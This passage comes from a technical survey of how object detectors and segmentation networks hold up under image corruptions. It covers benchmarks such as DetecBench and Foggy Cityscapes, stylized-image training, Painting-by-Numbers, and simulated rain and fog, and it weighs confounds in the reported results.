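| Year of release | rises more slowly than the clean score | rises more slowly than the clean score |

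The first and last rows can both be true. Robustness can lag behind clean accuracy even when better models are more robust, because a correlation only describes how reliably the two scores rise together. Suppose three detectors score 40, 50 and 60 on clean images and 2, 3 and 4 under their worst corruption. The scores are perfectly correlated, but the gap between them grows from 38 points to 56.

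For segmentation, the advantage of transformers is hard to separate from everything else that changed at the same time. DeepLabV3, DeepLabv3+ and PSPNet appear only with ResNet backbones, SegFormer only with its own transformer backbone, and UPerNet only with InternImage and the transformer BEiT. In almost every comparison, a different type of backbone therefore also means a different architecture. The exception is Mask2Former, which appears with two ResNets and three sizes of Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows. The fairest single comparison would be between Mask2Former with a ResNet-50 and Mask2Former with a Swin-Tiny, which is about the same size.

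Agnihotri and colleagues single out InternImage as generalizing better than the other segmentation models, but their text wrongly groups it with the transformer backbones. InternImage is a convolutional network built mainly on deformable convolution, which also made Faster R-CNN more robust in the Tübingen benchmark. Without InternImage, the remaining argument for transformers is that Swin, SegFormer and BEiT beat ResNets, a design from 2015. I think this is good evidence for modern backbones but rather weak evidence for attention.

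The detector results show the same pattern. Of the 60 COCO detectors, eleven have a Swin backbone and six have a ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network that borrows much of its layout and training recipe from transformers. The rest use ResNets or the closely related ResNeXts. Transformers clearly beat the convolutional backbones as a group, except that ConvNeXt-B generalizes about as well. The only detector in the list with a ConvNeXt-B is RTMDet, a one-stage model that the team also tested with a Swin-B. Most of the gap therefore seems to disappear when both backbones are modern and the head and size match. Five other detectors come with both a ConvNeXt-S and a Swin-S, and comparing scores within those pairs would test this better than the group comparison does.

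Pretraining is another confound. The standard weights for Swin-L, the largest Swin, are pretrained on the roughly 14 million images of ImageNet-22K, while ResNets usually start from the 1.3 million images of ImageNet-1K. GLIP and MM Grounding DINO, two of the detectors that do well with a Swin-L, were also trained on large sets of images paired with text. Their advantage could come from the attention, the number of parameters or the data, and DetecBench doesn't include either detector with a smaller backbone.

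DDQ-DETR, DINO (unrelated to the DINOv3 backbone discussed below) and Co-DETR are recent detectors that use object queries, as QueryInst does. With a Swin-L, they have high clean scores and generalize relatively well. With a ResNet-50, their clean scores are only decent and their robustness is very poor. This supports the Tübingen inference that robustness depends mainly on the backbone. QueryInst's good results on a ResNet-50 fit this inference less well, but those were averages, whereas GAM₃ depends on the few 3D corruptions on which almost every detector fails.

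### Size and year of release

On ADE20K, larger versions of every segmentation architecture except DeepLabV3 show some tendency to score higher under each corruption. The tendency is weak on Cityscapes. Detectors' scores correlate moderately with size, and CenterNet with a small ResNet-18 consistently does badly. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that design matters more than size.

The paper's main example for segmentation doesn't support this, because it concerns adversarial attacks and not corruptions. The paper reports that Mask2Former withstands attacks better than the much larger InternImage, but withdraws most of that claim in its appendix. Under a different attack setting, Mask2Former's mIoU on ADE20K fell to 0.35, compared with 3.8 for a small SegFormer, and the paper concludes that Mask2Former is merely harder to attack.

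SegFormer is a better test of the effect of size because its six sizes share one design and the same pretraining data. InternImage also comes in six sizes, but its largest versions were pretrained on larger datasets. In both families, larger models also do better on clean images. Size protects against corruption specifically only if larger models keep a larger share of their clean score, and GAM₃ does not measure that share.

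The comparison by year has a similar weakness, because the older segmentation models nearly all use ResNet backbones and the newer ones nearly all use others. The dates are also rough. The benchmark's list dates Mask2Former with a Swin backbone to June 2022, but Mask2Former with a ResNet to December 2017, years before Mask2Former existed. The slower growth of robustness is also partly due to how it is measured, at least for detectors, whose worst scores stay near the lowest possible value.

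Robustness results also carry over poorly between datasets. Clean scores on ADE20K and Cityscapes are closely correlated, but worst-case scores are only weakly correlated. A segmentation model that performs well on corrupted images of living rooms and landscapes may not be the best choice for corrupted images of streets.

### Recent real-time detectors

DetecBench's newest detector dates from January 2024, and the benchmark includes no models from YOLO, the most popular family of fast one-stage detectors. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), Becker, Weiss and colleagues tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and RT-DETR, a real-time detector with a transformer, on COCO images with corruptions from the Tübingen suite. All four lost accuracy steadily as severity increased. For the medium-sized YOLOv10, the share of accuracy lost varied widely between corruptions, as it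 did for Faster R-CNN in 2019.

Their comparison between detectors assigns each validation image one corruption, which it keeps at all five severities. One pass over the 5,000 images covers every corruption, which takes much less compute than a separate pass for each. The result is not quite an mPC, because AP ranks all boxes from all images in a single list, so confident false boxes on snowy images can lower the precision of correct boxes on blurred ones. mPC avoids this by averaging separate scores for each corruption.

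Becker and colleagues focus more on warning users when a detector is about to fail than on ranking detectors. When a detector returns no boxes, the street may be empty or the image may be too degraded for it to find anything, and the output looks the same in both cases. They attach a small network to the detector's backbone features and train it to place images with the same degradation close together, whatever the images show. The average position of clean training images serves as a reference, and a new image far from it triggers a warning. This distance separates clean from degraded images well, even though the test degradations differ from those used in training. The distance that triggers a warning may need to be reset for a new camera.

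### Segmentation from a text prompt

The models discussed so far have a fixed list of classes. *Open-vocabulary* models instead take class names as text, so a user can ask for "solar panel" without training a new model. The first Segment Anything Model (SAM), from 2023, outlined whatever a user pointed at without naming it, and could not take class names as text. Early robustness tests of SAM covered common corruptions, changes of style, occlusion and adversarial attacks. The later SAM 3 accepts text.

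*ROSE-SAM3* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RS-OVSS-C, a corruption benchmark for open-vocabulary segmentation of aerial and satellite images. It covers eight datasets and six corruptions: Gaussian noise, horizontal motion blur, downsampling, fog, shadow and stripes. Each corruption has one fixed strength. The fog is a uniform light-grey veil, and the shadow darkens only one ellipse in the image.

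The table shows mIoU averaged over the eight datasets. None of these methods trains on the target datasets. CLIP, which several of them use, is a model trained to match images with captions, and DINOv3 is a backbone trained on unlabeled images.

| Method | Built on | Clean | Average of six corruptions | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIP | DINOv3 | 35.5 | 32.9 | 31.9 |
| RSCLIP | CLIP and DINO | 40.0 | 35.7 | 34.0 |
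| SegEarth-OV | CLIP and DINO | 39.4* | 35.9 | 33.8 |
| CorrCLIP | MetaCLIP and DINO | 40.7* | 23.8 | 22.2 |
| ActiveSAM | SAM 3 | 47.9 | 50.0 | 48.1 |
| SegEarth-OV3 | SAM 3 | 53.8 | 51.8 | 48.4 |
| ROSE-SAM3 | SAM 3 | 57.3 | 54.7 | 52.4 |

\* Clean score taken from an earlier paper, not from the team's own run.

Gaussian noise is the most harmful corruption for all seven methods. The SAM 3 methods have the highest scores throughout, and SegEarth-OV3 and ROSE-SAM3 keep about 95% of their clean scores. VIP, the DINOv3 method, keeps 93%, but its clean score is much lower.

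Two rows give reason for caution about such percentages. ActiveSAM scores higher under every corruption than on clean images, which is hard to believe unless something else differed between the two runs. CorrCLIP appears to lose 17 points, but its scores barely vary between corruptions, from 22.2 to 24.6. A different set-up from the earlier paper's is a more likely explanation than damage from six unrelated degradations. The corrupted scores can be compared with each other, but the losses are reliable only where the clean score comes from a matching run.

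Losses of two or three points also look small next to those on Cityscapes, where strong networks fell below 20 under noise. But the benchmarks differ in strength of corruption, type of image and clean score, so the small losses don't prove that SAM 3 is robust in general. A model pretrained on huge image collections has also very likely been trained on many noisy, hazy and blurred images. The rule on unseen corruptions is hard to apply here because it was written for models with a known training set.

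The results of open-vocabulary models also depend on the wording of the prompt. ROSE-SAM3 leaves SAM 3 unchanged and adds at most two further descriptions per class, chosen by how SAM 3 responds to unlabelled clean images from the target dataset. On four datasets, the extra descriptions raised the average corrupted score from 52.0 to 55.1. Clean and corrupted scores rose by similar amounts on the two of these datasets for which Song and colleagues report both gains, by 1.3 and 1.4 points on OpenEarthMap and by 4.5 and 5.2 on Vaihingen. Better wording mostly improves segmentation on clean and corrupted images alike, much as pyramid pooling did in DeepLabv3+, and adds little protection specific to corruption.

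### A small network against larger ones

*Camouflaged object detection* means finding animals and other objects that blend into their background. Despite its name, it is closer to segmentation, because the task is to mark the object's pixels. In *COD10K-C*, Sayem (2026) applied eight corruptions at five severities to 2,026 test images and compared three established networks with a new one, RobustCODLite. The new network has 7.2 million parameters, while SINet-v2 and ZoomNet have more than 30 million each.

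The score is the Dice coefficient, twice the overlap between prediction and truth divided by the sum of their areas. The table gives it on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINet-v2 | 73.4 | 64.4 | 87.7% |
| ZoomNet | 69.9 | 59.3 | 84.8% |
| PFNet | 68.1 | 57.3 | 84.1% |
| RobustCODLite | 68.5 | 63.2 | 92.3% |
| RobustCODLite, no corruptions in training | 68.3 | 59.1 | 86.5% |
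| Plain network with the same backbone | 68.0 | 57.6 | 84.7% |

The smallest network keeps the largest share of its performance, 92.3%, but Sayem trained it on all eight test corruptions, at severities 1 to 4. This breaks the rule that Hendrycks and Dietterich set for ImageNet-C. Sayem used the public weights of the other three networks without retraining them. Without corrupted training images, the smallest network keeps 86.5%, which is within the range of the larger networks. The plain version, which also lacks the other additions, keeps 84.7%, about the same as ZoomNet.

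A network about a quarter of the size can therefore be just as robust in relative terms, although SINet-v2 still has the best average under corruption. The evidence is limited because each version was trained only once and no larger network was trained by the same recipe. It is still enough to reject the idea that more parameters always bring more robustness, and it agrees with the only moderate correlations in DetecBench.

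The ranking again depends on whether the models are compared by average or worst-case score. SINet-v2 has the higher average, 64.4 to RobustCODLite's 63.2, but its worst score is 54.9, under motion blur, while RobustCODLite's is 56.6, under Gaussian noise. At severity 5, which it never saw in training, RobustCODLite leads by 56.2 to 43.9 under motion blur but only by 47.7 to 46.6 under Gaussian noise. The motion blur is always horizontal in both training and testing, so the large lead may not hold when a camera shakes in another direction.

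## Training on stylized images to resist corruption

Much of RobustCODLite's robustness came from training on the test corruptions. Michaelis and colleagues tried training detectors without any of the 15 corruptions. They redrew each training photograph with the texture of a randomly chosen painting.

The idea came from image classification. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet recognize objects by texture more than by shape. A network they trained on stylized ImageNet images relied more on shape and was more robust to corruption. The reasoning is that noise, snow and compression destroy fine texture before they destroy outlines. If a car in the training set can have the brushwork of a seascape, the network can't recognize it by texture and has to learn its outline.

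### Replacing the texture

The style transfer method, *adaptive instance normalization* (AdaIN), works on the features inside a network. An encoder $f$, taken from the early layers of an older classification network, turns both the photograph $c$ and the painting $s$ into feature maps. Each map records where one visual pattern occurs and how strongly. AdaIN then gives every map of the photograph the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the painting's map:

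$$z = \sigma(f(s))\,\frac{f(c) - \mu(f(c))}{\sigma(f(c))} + \mu(f(s)).$$

A second network, the decoder, turns $z$ back into an image. If one feature map of the photograph has the values 2, 4 and 6 at three positions, and the painting's map has a mean of 10 and twice the spread, the new values are 6, 10 and 14. All three values are larger, but the highest and lowest are still in the same places. Objects therefore roughly keep their outlines, and the boxes drawn for the photograph still fit.

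### Results for detection

Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 on normal images, on stylized images, or on both together.

| Dataset | Training images | Clean | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (AP50) | normal | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| | stylized | 68.0 | 50.0 | 73.5% |
| | both | 80.4 | 56.2 | 69.9% |
| COCO (AP) | normal | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| | stylized | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6% |
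| | both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9% |
| Cityscapes (AP) | normal | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
| | stylized | 28.5 | 14.7 | 51.5% |
| | both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47.4% |

Training on both gives the highest corrupted score on every dataset. The clean score hardly changes on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes, but it falls by 1.7 points on COCO. The paper describes the method as basically free, with gains of 16%, 12% and 41% on corrupted images and losses of 0–2% on clean ones. But the gains are relative and the losses are in points; the relative loss on clean COCO images is almost 5%. Switching from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 raised the corrupted COCO score slightly more, to 20.9, and also raised the clean score. However, a larger backbone makes the detector slower.

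Adding a stylized copy of each image doubles the size of the training set. If the number of epochs stayed the same, as the training description suggests, the detector trained on both normal and stylized images also trained for twice as many steps. Training a detector for that long on normal images alone would show how much the extra steps contribute. They can't explain the whole benefit of stylized images, because the detector trained only on stylized Cityscapes images had no extra steps and still gained 2.5 points under corruption.

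Outlines matter more for instance segmentation than for object detection, and stylization can shift them slightly, but this did little visible harm. Training Mask R-CNN on both original and stylized images raised its mask AP on corrupted Cityscapes images from 10.0 to 14.9 and lowered its AP on clean images from 32.7 to 32.1. On COCO, corrupted AP rose from 16.9 to 19.0, and clean AP fell from 34.2 to 32.9.

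An option that takes less work is to stylize only the ImageNet images used to pretrain the backbone, then train the detector on normal photographs. Michaelis and colleagues tested this with an older version of Faster R-CNN that has lower baseline scores, so only the gains can be compared with those in the previous table.

| Pretraining images | PASCAL VOC clean | PASCAL VOC mPC | COCO clean | COCO mPC |
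|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.9 | 45.7 | 31.8 | 15.5 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 75.1 | 48.2 | 29.8 | 15.3 |
| Both | 78.0 | 50.6 | 31.1 | 16.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 79.0 | 48.9 | 32.3 | 16.2 |

Pretraining the backbone on stylized images raises scores under corruption by at most 4.9 points on PASCAL VOC and 0.7 on COCO, compared with 7.6 and 2.2 for stylizing the detection images. The gains are probably smaller because the backbone goes back to relying on texture when it trains on normal photographs. On PASCAL VOC, a final round of ordinary ImageNet training removes about a third of the gain, which fits this explanation.

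### Painting over the label map

Kamann, Güssefeld and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers*, tried the same style transfer on Cityscapes and noticed that the stylized images were noisy. A network trained on them might resist noise because it saw similar noise in training rather than because it learned shapes, so they looked for a method that doesn't add such noise.

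Segmentation datasets already contain a texture-free version of every image, namely the label map. Painting-by-Numbers (unrelated to the Painter by Numbers collection, which supplied the paintings for the detection experiment) gives each class in the map a random colour and blends the result $P$ with the photograph $I$:

$$I' = \alpha P + (1-\alpha)\,I.$$

The team did this to half the images in every batch, drawing $\alpha$ at random from a range that started at 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the backbone, and ended at 0.99. Training took only about 2.5% longer. Some of the original texture has to remain. When $\alpha$ was always 1, the network learned to segment both photographs and painted maps but became no more robust, apparently because it treated them as two separate tasks. Using each class's average colour instead of a random one didn't help either, because the network could learn the colours.

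The table shows mIoU on corrupted Cityscapes images for DeepLabv3+ with two backbones. The last row is the average over all 16 corruptions tested, and the noise scores leave out the strongest levels.

| Corruption | ResNet-50, normal | ResNet-50, painted | Xception-41, normal | Xception-41, painted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 76.6 | 76.1 | 77.8 | 78.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 10.7 | 35.7 | 27.9 | 46.9 |
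| Saturation | 41.7 | 60.5 | 51.7 | 68.8 |
| Contrast | 52.7 | 64.2 | 56.9 | 60.2 |
| Fog | 56.2 | 61.0 | 57.6 | 65.7 |
| Defocus blur | 55.2 | 53.5 | 54.9 | 54.2 |
| Snow | 12.9 | 10.6 | 18.2 | 19.3 |
| JPEG | 23.4 | 21.3 | 38.5 | 15.7 |
| **Average of 16** | **37.1** | **46.0** | **44.6** | **50.8** |

On average, these gains are larger than those from any architectural change Kamann and Rother tested, and performance on clean images barely drops. However, Xception-41 loses 22.8 points under JPEG compression and Xception-71 loses 13.9, although the paper describes the losses as mostly marginal. Kamann and colleagues explain that JPEG compression damages object boundaries and creates false ones, which hurts a network that depends on boundaries. They give a similar reason for the lack of improvement under blur.

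The team chose the range of $\alpha$ by testing on Gaussian noise, which ImageNet-C reserves for the final test. The reported gains on Gaussian noise and similar types of noise are therefore probably somewhat too high, though choosing between a few settings is unlikely to account for 25 points.

To check that the network had learned shapes, the team replaced the texture of one class at a time with a flat average colour. The ResNet-50 network with normal training found 24.5% of the car pixels, while the one trained on painted images found 78.6%. For buildings, which have no typical outline, the share was 88.9% with normal training and 51.2% with painted images. A network that relies on shape would be expected to show this contrast. However, the test is not quite independent of the training, because the painted images also contain flat patches of colour.

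### Several paintings in one street scene

Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, returned to AdaIN but used several paintings per image. They scattered $n$ random points over the image and assigned each pixel to its nearest point, which divided the image into *Voronoi cells*. Each cell got the style of a different painting with probability $p$ and otherwise kept its original texture. Cell borders cut across roads and cars, so a sudden change of texture no longer marked the edge of an object.

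The team trained DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-50, and the small transformer SegFormer-B1, from random weights on Cityscapes. They trained each version three times, which makes the results more reliable than those of most experiments described so far. Stylizing 16 cells takes about four seconds per image, so they prepared the images in advance.

Their robustness score is rPC computed from mIoU, but the corruptions are different: lower contrast, uniform noise, blur, a filter that keeps only fine detail, and *phase noise*, which scrambles the positions of patterns. For three of these, the listed strengths include zero, which leaves the image unaltered and so slightly raises every model's score.

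The team also measured shape bias, using the method from *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*. It tests a network on one set of images whose texture has been smoothed away and another whose patches have been shuffled, leaving texture but little shape. With $S$ and $T$ as typical mIoU values on the two sets, the score is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{shape}}/S}{\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{shape}}/S + \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{texture}}/T},$$

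so 0 means pure reliance on texture and 1 pure reliance on shape. The table gives the results for DeepLabV3+. Where the paper shows robustness only in a chart, the last column describes it in words.

| Training images | Clean mIoU | Shape bias | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.4 | 0.48 | 27.1% |
| One painting per image | 59.9 | 0.77 | about the same as normal |
| 16 cells, all stylized | 63.4 | 0.79 | 53.9% |
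| 16 cells, half stylized | 71.1 | 0.66 | closer to 53.9% than to 27.1% |
| Texture smoothed away | 52.4 | 0.84 | slightly above normal |

With 16 stylized cells, the robustness score doubles, but the score on clean images falls by 11 points. The improvement is not just an effect of the lower clean score, because the average mIoU under corruption, found by multiplying the two columns, rises from about 20 to about 34. Stylizing half the cells lowers the clean score by only 3.3 points and keeps most of the benefit, but it does almost nothing against blur.

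For SegFormer, four stylized cells worked best. Its robustness score rose from 32.5% to 57.8%, while its clean mIoU fell from 67.8 to 58.1. (The baseline of 32.54 is identical to the network's mIoU on smoothed images elsewhere in the paper, so it may be a copying error.)

The losses on clean images are mostly in rare classes. With 16 stylized cells, DeepLabV3+'s score drops from 59.7 to 33.9 on motorcycles but only from 98.0 to 96.8 on road. On PASCAL Context, a dataset of everyday scenes with 33 classes, stylization lowers DeepLabV3+'s clean mIoU from 52.3 to 39.9 at best, and the score for sheep falls by more than 20 points. Hamscher and colleagues report no corruption scores for that dataset, so their evidence that stylization improves robustness to corruption comes only from Cityscapes.

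### Is shape the reason?

The DeepLabV3+ results do not fit well with the theory behind stylization, that greater shape bias makes a network more robust. Stylizing each image with one painting raises shape bias almost as much as using 16 cells, but does not improve robustness. Smoothing away the texture produces the strongest shape bias in the table and only a small gain in robustness. Hamscher and colleagues conclude that shape bias correlates with robustness among stylized models, but the network trained with one painting per image is a clear exception.

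*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) similarly concludes that, in image classification, stylization helps because it is a strong form of augmentation, whatever features the network learns, and that greater shape bias is mostly a by-product. According to Hamscher and colleagues, its experiments included training on edge maps, which increased shape bias without improving robustness. Robin Hutmacher and Jan Hendrik Metzen, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, had earlier worked on Painting-by-Numbers and attributed its success to shape.

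It is also unclear why stylizing each image with one painting failed for segmentation when it raised Faster R-CNN's rPC on Cityscapes from 33% to 52% in detection. The two experiments differ in task, pretraining and corruptions, and any of these could explain the different results.

### The resemblance objection

If stylization is simply strong augmentation, its benefits may depend on the type of corruption. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue that augmentation helps most when it looks like the test corruptions, even if researchers have excluded those corruptions from training. Their first example uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images for classification. Training on overlaid, slightly shifted copies of an image greatly reduced errors under motion blur, because such copies look blurred. Changing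 the colours did not help.

To measure resemblance, they describe an image transformation $t$ by the average change it causes in a classifier's features, $f(t)$. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption $c$ is then the distance from the corruption's average to the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations $a$:

$$d = \min_{a}\, \left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \right\rVert.$$

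Mintun and colleagues measure the distance between a corruption and a set of training augmentations by the closest augmented sample rather than the average, because a network needs only a few similar examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy training images was almost zero. They also trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of the 15 common corruptions, smaller distances went with lower error, with rank correlations above 0.6. The correlation was 0.90 for impulse noise but only 0.27 for brightness.

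They then built a second benchmark from ten corruptions that are as different as possible from those in ImageNet-C, including checkerboard patterns and wave-like interference. They set the strengths so that a normally trained ResNet-50 performs equally well on both benchmarks. The table shows error rates, so lower is better.

| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar |
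|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen edits) | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Normal and stylized images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix (blends of simple edits) | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |

On the ten new corruptions, training on stylized images keeps only a third of its gain. It lowers the error for four of them and raises it for the other six. Most of the 1.9-point average gain comes from one type of noise, which Mintun and colleagues acknowledge is similar in concept to impulse noise. Without that noise, the average gain is 0.6 points.

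This does not prove that resemblance explains the effect of stylized images. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measure does not cover stylization, and they suggest that stylization may mainly help against corruptions that affect fine detail. They also found some generalization, with broad methods such as AugMix keeping more of their gains than narrow ones such as Patch Gaussian. They argue that a wide variety of augmentations is more likely to include something similar to a new corruption. All their experiments are on image classification.

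Still, the objection fits Painting-by-Numbers well. Inside each painted region, the method mixes the photograph with one flat colour, which lowers contrast much as the contrast and fog corruptions do. With $\alpha$ between 0.7 and 0.99, 1–30% of the original contrast remains, compared with 5–40% for the contrast corruption and 25–40% for fog. The gains on these two corruptions are therefore weak evidence of general robustness. The much larger gains on noise are stronger evidence because the painted images contain no added noise.

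Kamann and colleagues saw noise in stylized Cityscapes images, so stylized training may also help detectors because the training images resemble the test corruptions. However, Michaelis and colleagues report fairly consistent improvements across corruption types, which noise alone would not explain. Testing the stylized detectors on the ten dissimilar corruptions, for which Mintun and colleagues have published code, would be a more direct check.

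## Rain, fog, snow and reflections simulated from optics and scene depth

The standard fog, snow and blur corruptions ignore distance because their functions take only a flat image as input. Given the distance to each pixel, a program can add more fog to distant objects, scatter raindrops through the air in front of the camera, and simulate light bending through water on a windscreen. Cityscapes suits this well because it includes stereo pairs, left and right images from which software can estimate depth.

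### Fog that thickens with distance

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, built Foggy Cityscapes on the standard optical model of daytime fog. For a pixel $x$ of a clear image $R$, the foggy image is

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + L\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta\,\ell(x)}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the object's distance from the camera in metres, $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and $L$ is the colour of the daylight that the fog scatters into the lens. The *attenuation coefficient* $\beta$ sets the fog's density. When $\beta$ is small, it is roughly the share of the remaining light that the fog removes in each metre, so $\beta = 0.01$ means about 1% per metre.

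Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which $t$ falls to 5%, which works out as $2.996/\beta$. Fog means a visibility below one kilometre, so $\beta$ must be at least 0.003.

| $\beta$ (per metre) | Visibility | Light surviving from 20 m | Light surviving from 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 90% | 61% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 82% | 37% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 67% | 14% |

When $\beta = 0.01$, a dark car of brightness 0.2 in fog of brightness 0.9 has an apparent brightness of 0.33 at 20 metres, still clearly darker than the fog. At 100 metres, its apparent brightness is 0.64.

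In areas of even haze, ImageNet-C's fog reduces contrast to between 40% and 25% of the original, regardless of distance. In a Foggy Cityscapes image with $\beta = 0.01$, contrast falls to 40% for objects 92 metres away and to 25% for objects 139 metres away. ImageNet-C's fog also has thicker and thinner patches, as real fog can, which the optical model with a constant $\beta$ leaves out.

Most of the work in Foggy Cityscapes went into repairing the depth maps, which have large holes and errors. Sakaridis and colleagues proceed as follows:

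1. They compare the left and right pictures and discard the depth of any pixel whose colour doesn't match its counterpart.
2. They divide the picture into about 2,000 small regions of similar colour and fit a flat surface to each region that has enough valid depth values.
3. They give every other region the surface of a nearby region with a similar colour.
4. They convert depth into distance and compute $t$.
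5. They smooth $t$ with a filter that follows the edges in the colour photograph.

Stereo depth measures how far a point lies in front of the camera's image plane, but light from a point off the camera's axis travels a longer, slanted path. At 25 degrees off the axis, a point's distance from the camera is about 10% greater than its depth.

Even with more accurate depth, fog added to a sunny scene with sharp shadows doesn't look much like real fog, and most Cityscapes scenes have a clear sky. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore kept only overcast scenes in which their program had taken the fog colour from a sky pixel. This left 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled training and validation images, with only 52 from the validation set. They rendered these images at five fog densities, from $\beta = 0.005$ to 0.06. *Cooperative Semantic Segmentation and Image Restoration in Adverse Environmental Conditions*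 (Xia, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a Foggy Cityscapes of 5,000 images, which must include the sunny ones.

Later versions of the fog simulation try to improve the boundaries between near and far objects, where depth errors are most visible. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Foggy Scene* (2019) uses the labelled outlines of individual objects to keep these boundaries sharp, and also reduces the leaking of surface colours into the fog. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) does not need these corrections because it adds fog to computer-generated street scenes with perfect depth, which makes the fog cleaner but means the streets are artificial.

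When Sakaridis and colleagues tested Dilation10, a convolutional segmentation network, its score fell rapidly as $\beta$ rose. Versions they fine-tuned on a single fog density performed fairly well in any thinner fog but got worse in thicker fog. Fine-tuning helped most with parts of the scene more than 50 metres away, which fits the formula.

Some of the loss in dense fog is unavoidable. At $\beta = 0.06$, only 0.25% of the light from an object 100 metres away survives. This shrinks the full range from black to white to 0.6 of one brightness step, which disappears when pixel values are rounded to whole numbers. Even a perfect model could only guess the labelled object from its surroundings.

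### Rain in the air, on the glass and on the road

Rain appears in images as streaks in the air, drops on the windscreen and water on the road, and most simulations cover only some of these. In *Simulation of Falling Rain for Robustness Testing of Video-Based Surround Sensing Systems*, Hospach, Müller and Bringmann simulate the streaks. Their program reconstructs the scene in three dimensions, calculates how much rain to place in each part of the space between camera and background, and draws every drop as a thin white triangle, which is more opaque in heavier rain. The program ignores refraction inside falling drops, which would make very little visible difference.

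In *Towards Robust CNN-based Object Detection through Augmentation with Synthetic Rain Variations*, Volk, Müller and colleagues checked these streaks against real ones. They recorded a scene in rain averaging 52 mm per hour and again just after it stopped, then added simulated rain to the dry images. To compare the real and simulated rain, they counted how many of the 20 best corner points an algorithm could still match correctly to a separate dry image.

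| Images | Corner points matched |
|---|---|
| Dry | 16.27 |
| Real rain, 52 mm per hour | 15.71 |
| Simulated, 40 mm per hour | 15.57 |
| Simulated, 70 mm per hour | 13.86 |
| Simulated, 100 mm per hour | 13.14 |

Volk and colleagues conclude that simulated rain has similar effects to real rain. Both reduce the number of matches, but the simulation seems to reduce it too much. Interpolating between the simulated results at 40 and 70 mm per hour gives about 14.9 matches at 52 mm per hour, a loss of 1.4, compared with 0.6 in the real rain. These averages come from only seven frames per condition, so the true gap could be smaller.

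Estimates of how much rain harms object detection differ widely. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, combined a simulator of falling particles with an estimate of the scene's lighting to give rain streaks a plausible brightness. On the driving datasets KITTI and Cityscapes, performance fell by about 15% for object detection and about 60% for semantic segmentation. The follow-up, *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020), added nuScenes, a dataset of street scenes from the US and Singapore, and reported losses of the same size, along with a sixfold increase in depth estimation error. However, von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann (2018), in *Rendering Physically Correct Raindrops on Windshields for Robustness Verification of Camera-based Object*, write that falling rain did not affect object detection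 in their tests unless it was extremely violent.

The amount of rain may explain much of this. The introduction to *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* calls 100 mm per hour a typical autumn shower, and its opening picture shows 200 mm per hour. Volk and colleagues treat 40 mm in an hour as the extreme for Europe. A rate of 100 mm per hour is hard to accept as typical, even though a short burst can be much heavier than the hourly total suggests. Readers can tell little about a car's safety from a loss of 15% or 60% unless they know how heavy the rain was.

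Drops on the windscreen need a different optical model because each one acts as a small lens. Von Bernuth and colleagues model a drop as a slice of a sphere resting on tilted glass. For every pixel that a drop covers, their program sends a ray from the camera into the water, uses Snell's law to bend it where it enters and leaves the drop, and follows it into a three-dimensional reconstruction of the street. The pixel takes the colour of the reconstructed point closest to the ray. The program then blurs the drops because they are too close to the camera to be in focus.

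RRC, then one of the best detectors on KITTI, was tested on 450 images with and without raindrops. A detection counted as correct only if its box overlapped the true box by at least 70%.

| AP on KITTI | Without drops | With drops | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 81.79 | 80.61 | 1.18 |
| Cars | 85.78 | 84.92 | 0.86 |
| Pedestrians | 55.20 | 51.20 | 4.00 |

The loss is surprisingly small for an effect that covers parts of the scene. It is largest for pedestrians, which von Bernuth and colleagues attribute to their size, since a drop can hide a whole pedestrian but only part of a car. With so few images, some of the difference between classes may also be due to chance.

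Volk and colleagues then combined streaks, drops and changes in brightness. They trained two detectors on KITTI and tested them on 468 images with 360 combinations of rainfall, angle and brightness. Rainfall went up to 80 mm per hour, and brightness ranged from 25% to 200% of the original. Each combination had between 1,000 and 2,000 drops on the virtual windscreen, though only some were in the camera's view.

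| Detector | Average AP | Lowest AP | Highest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 41.45 | 2.92 | 52.67 |
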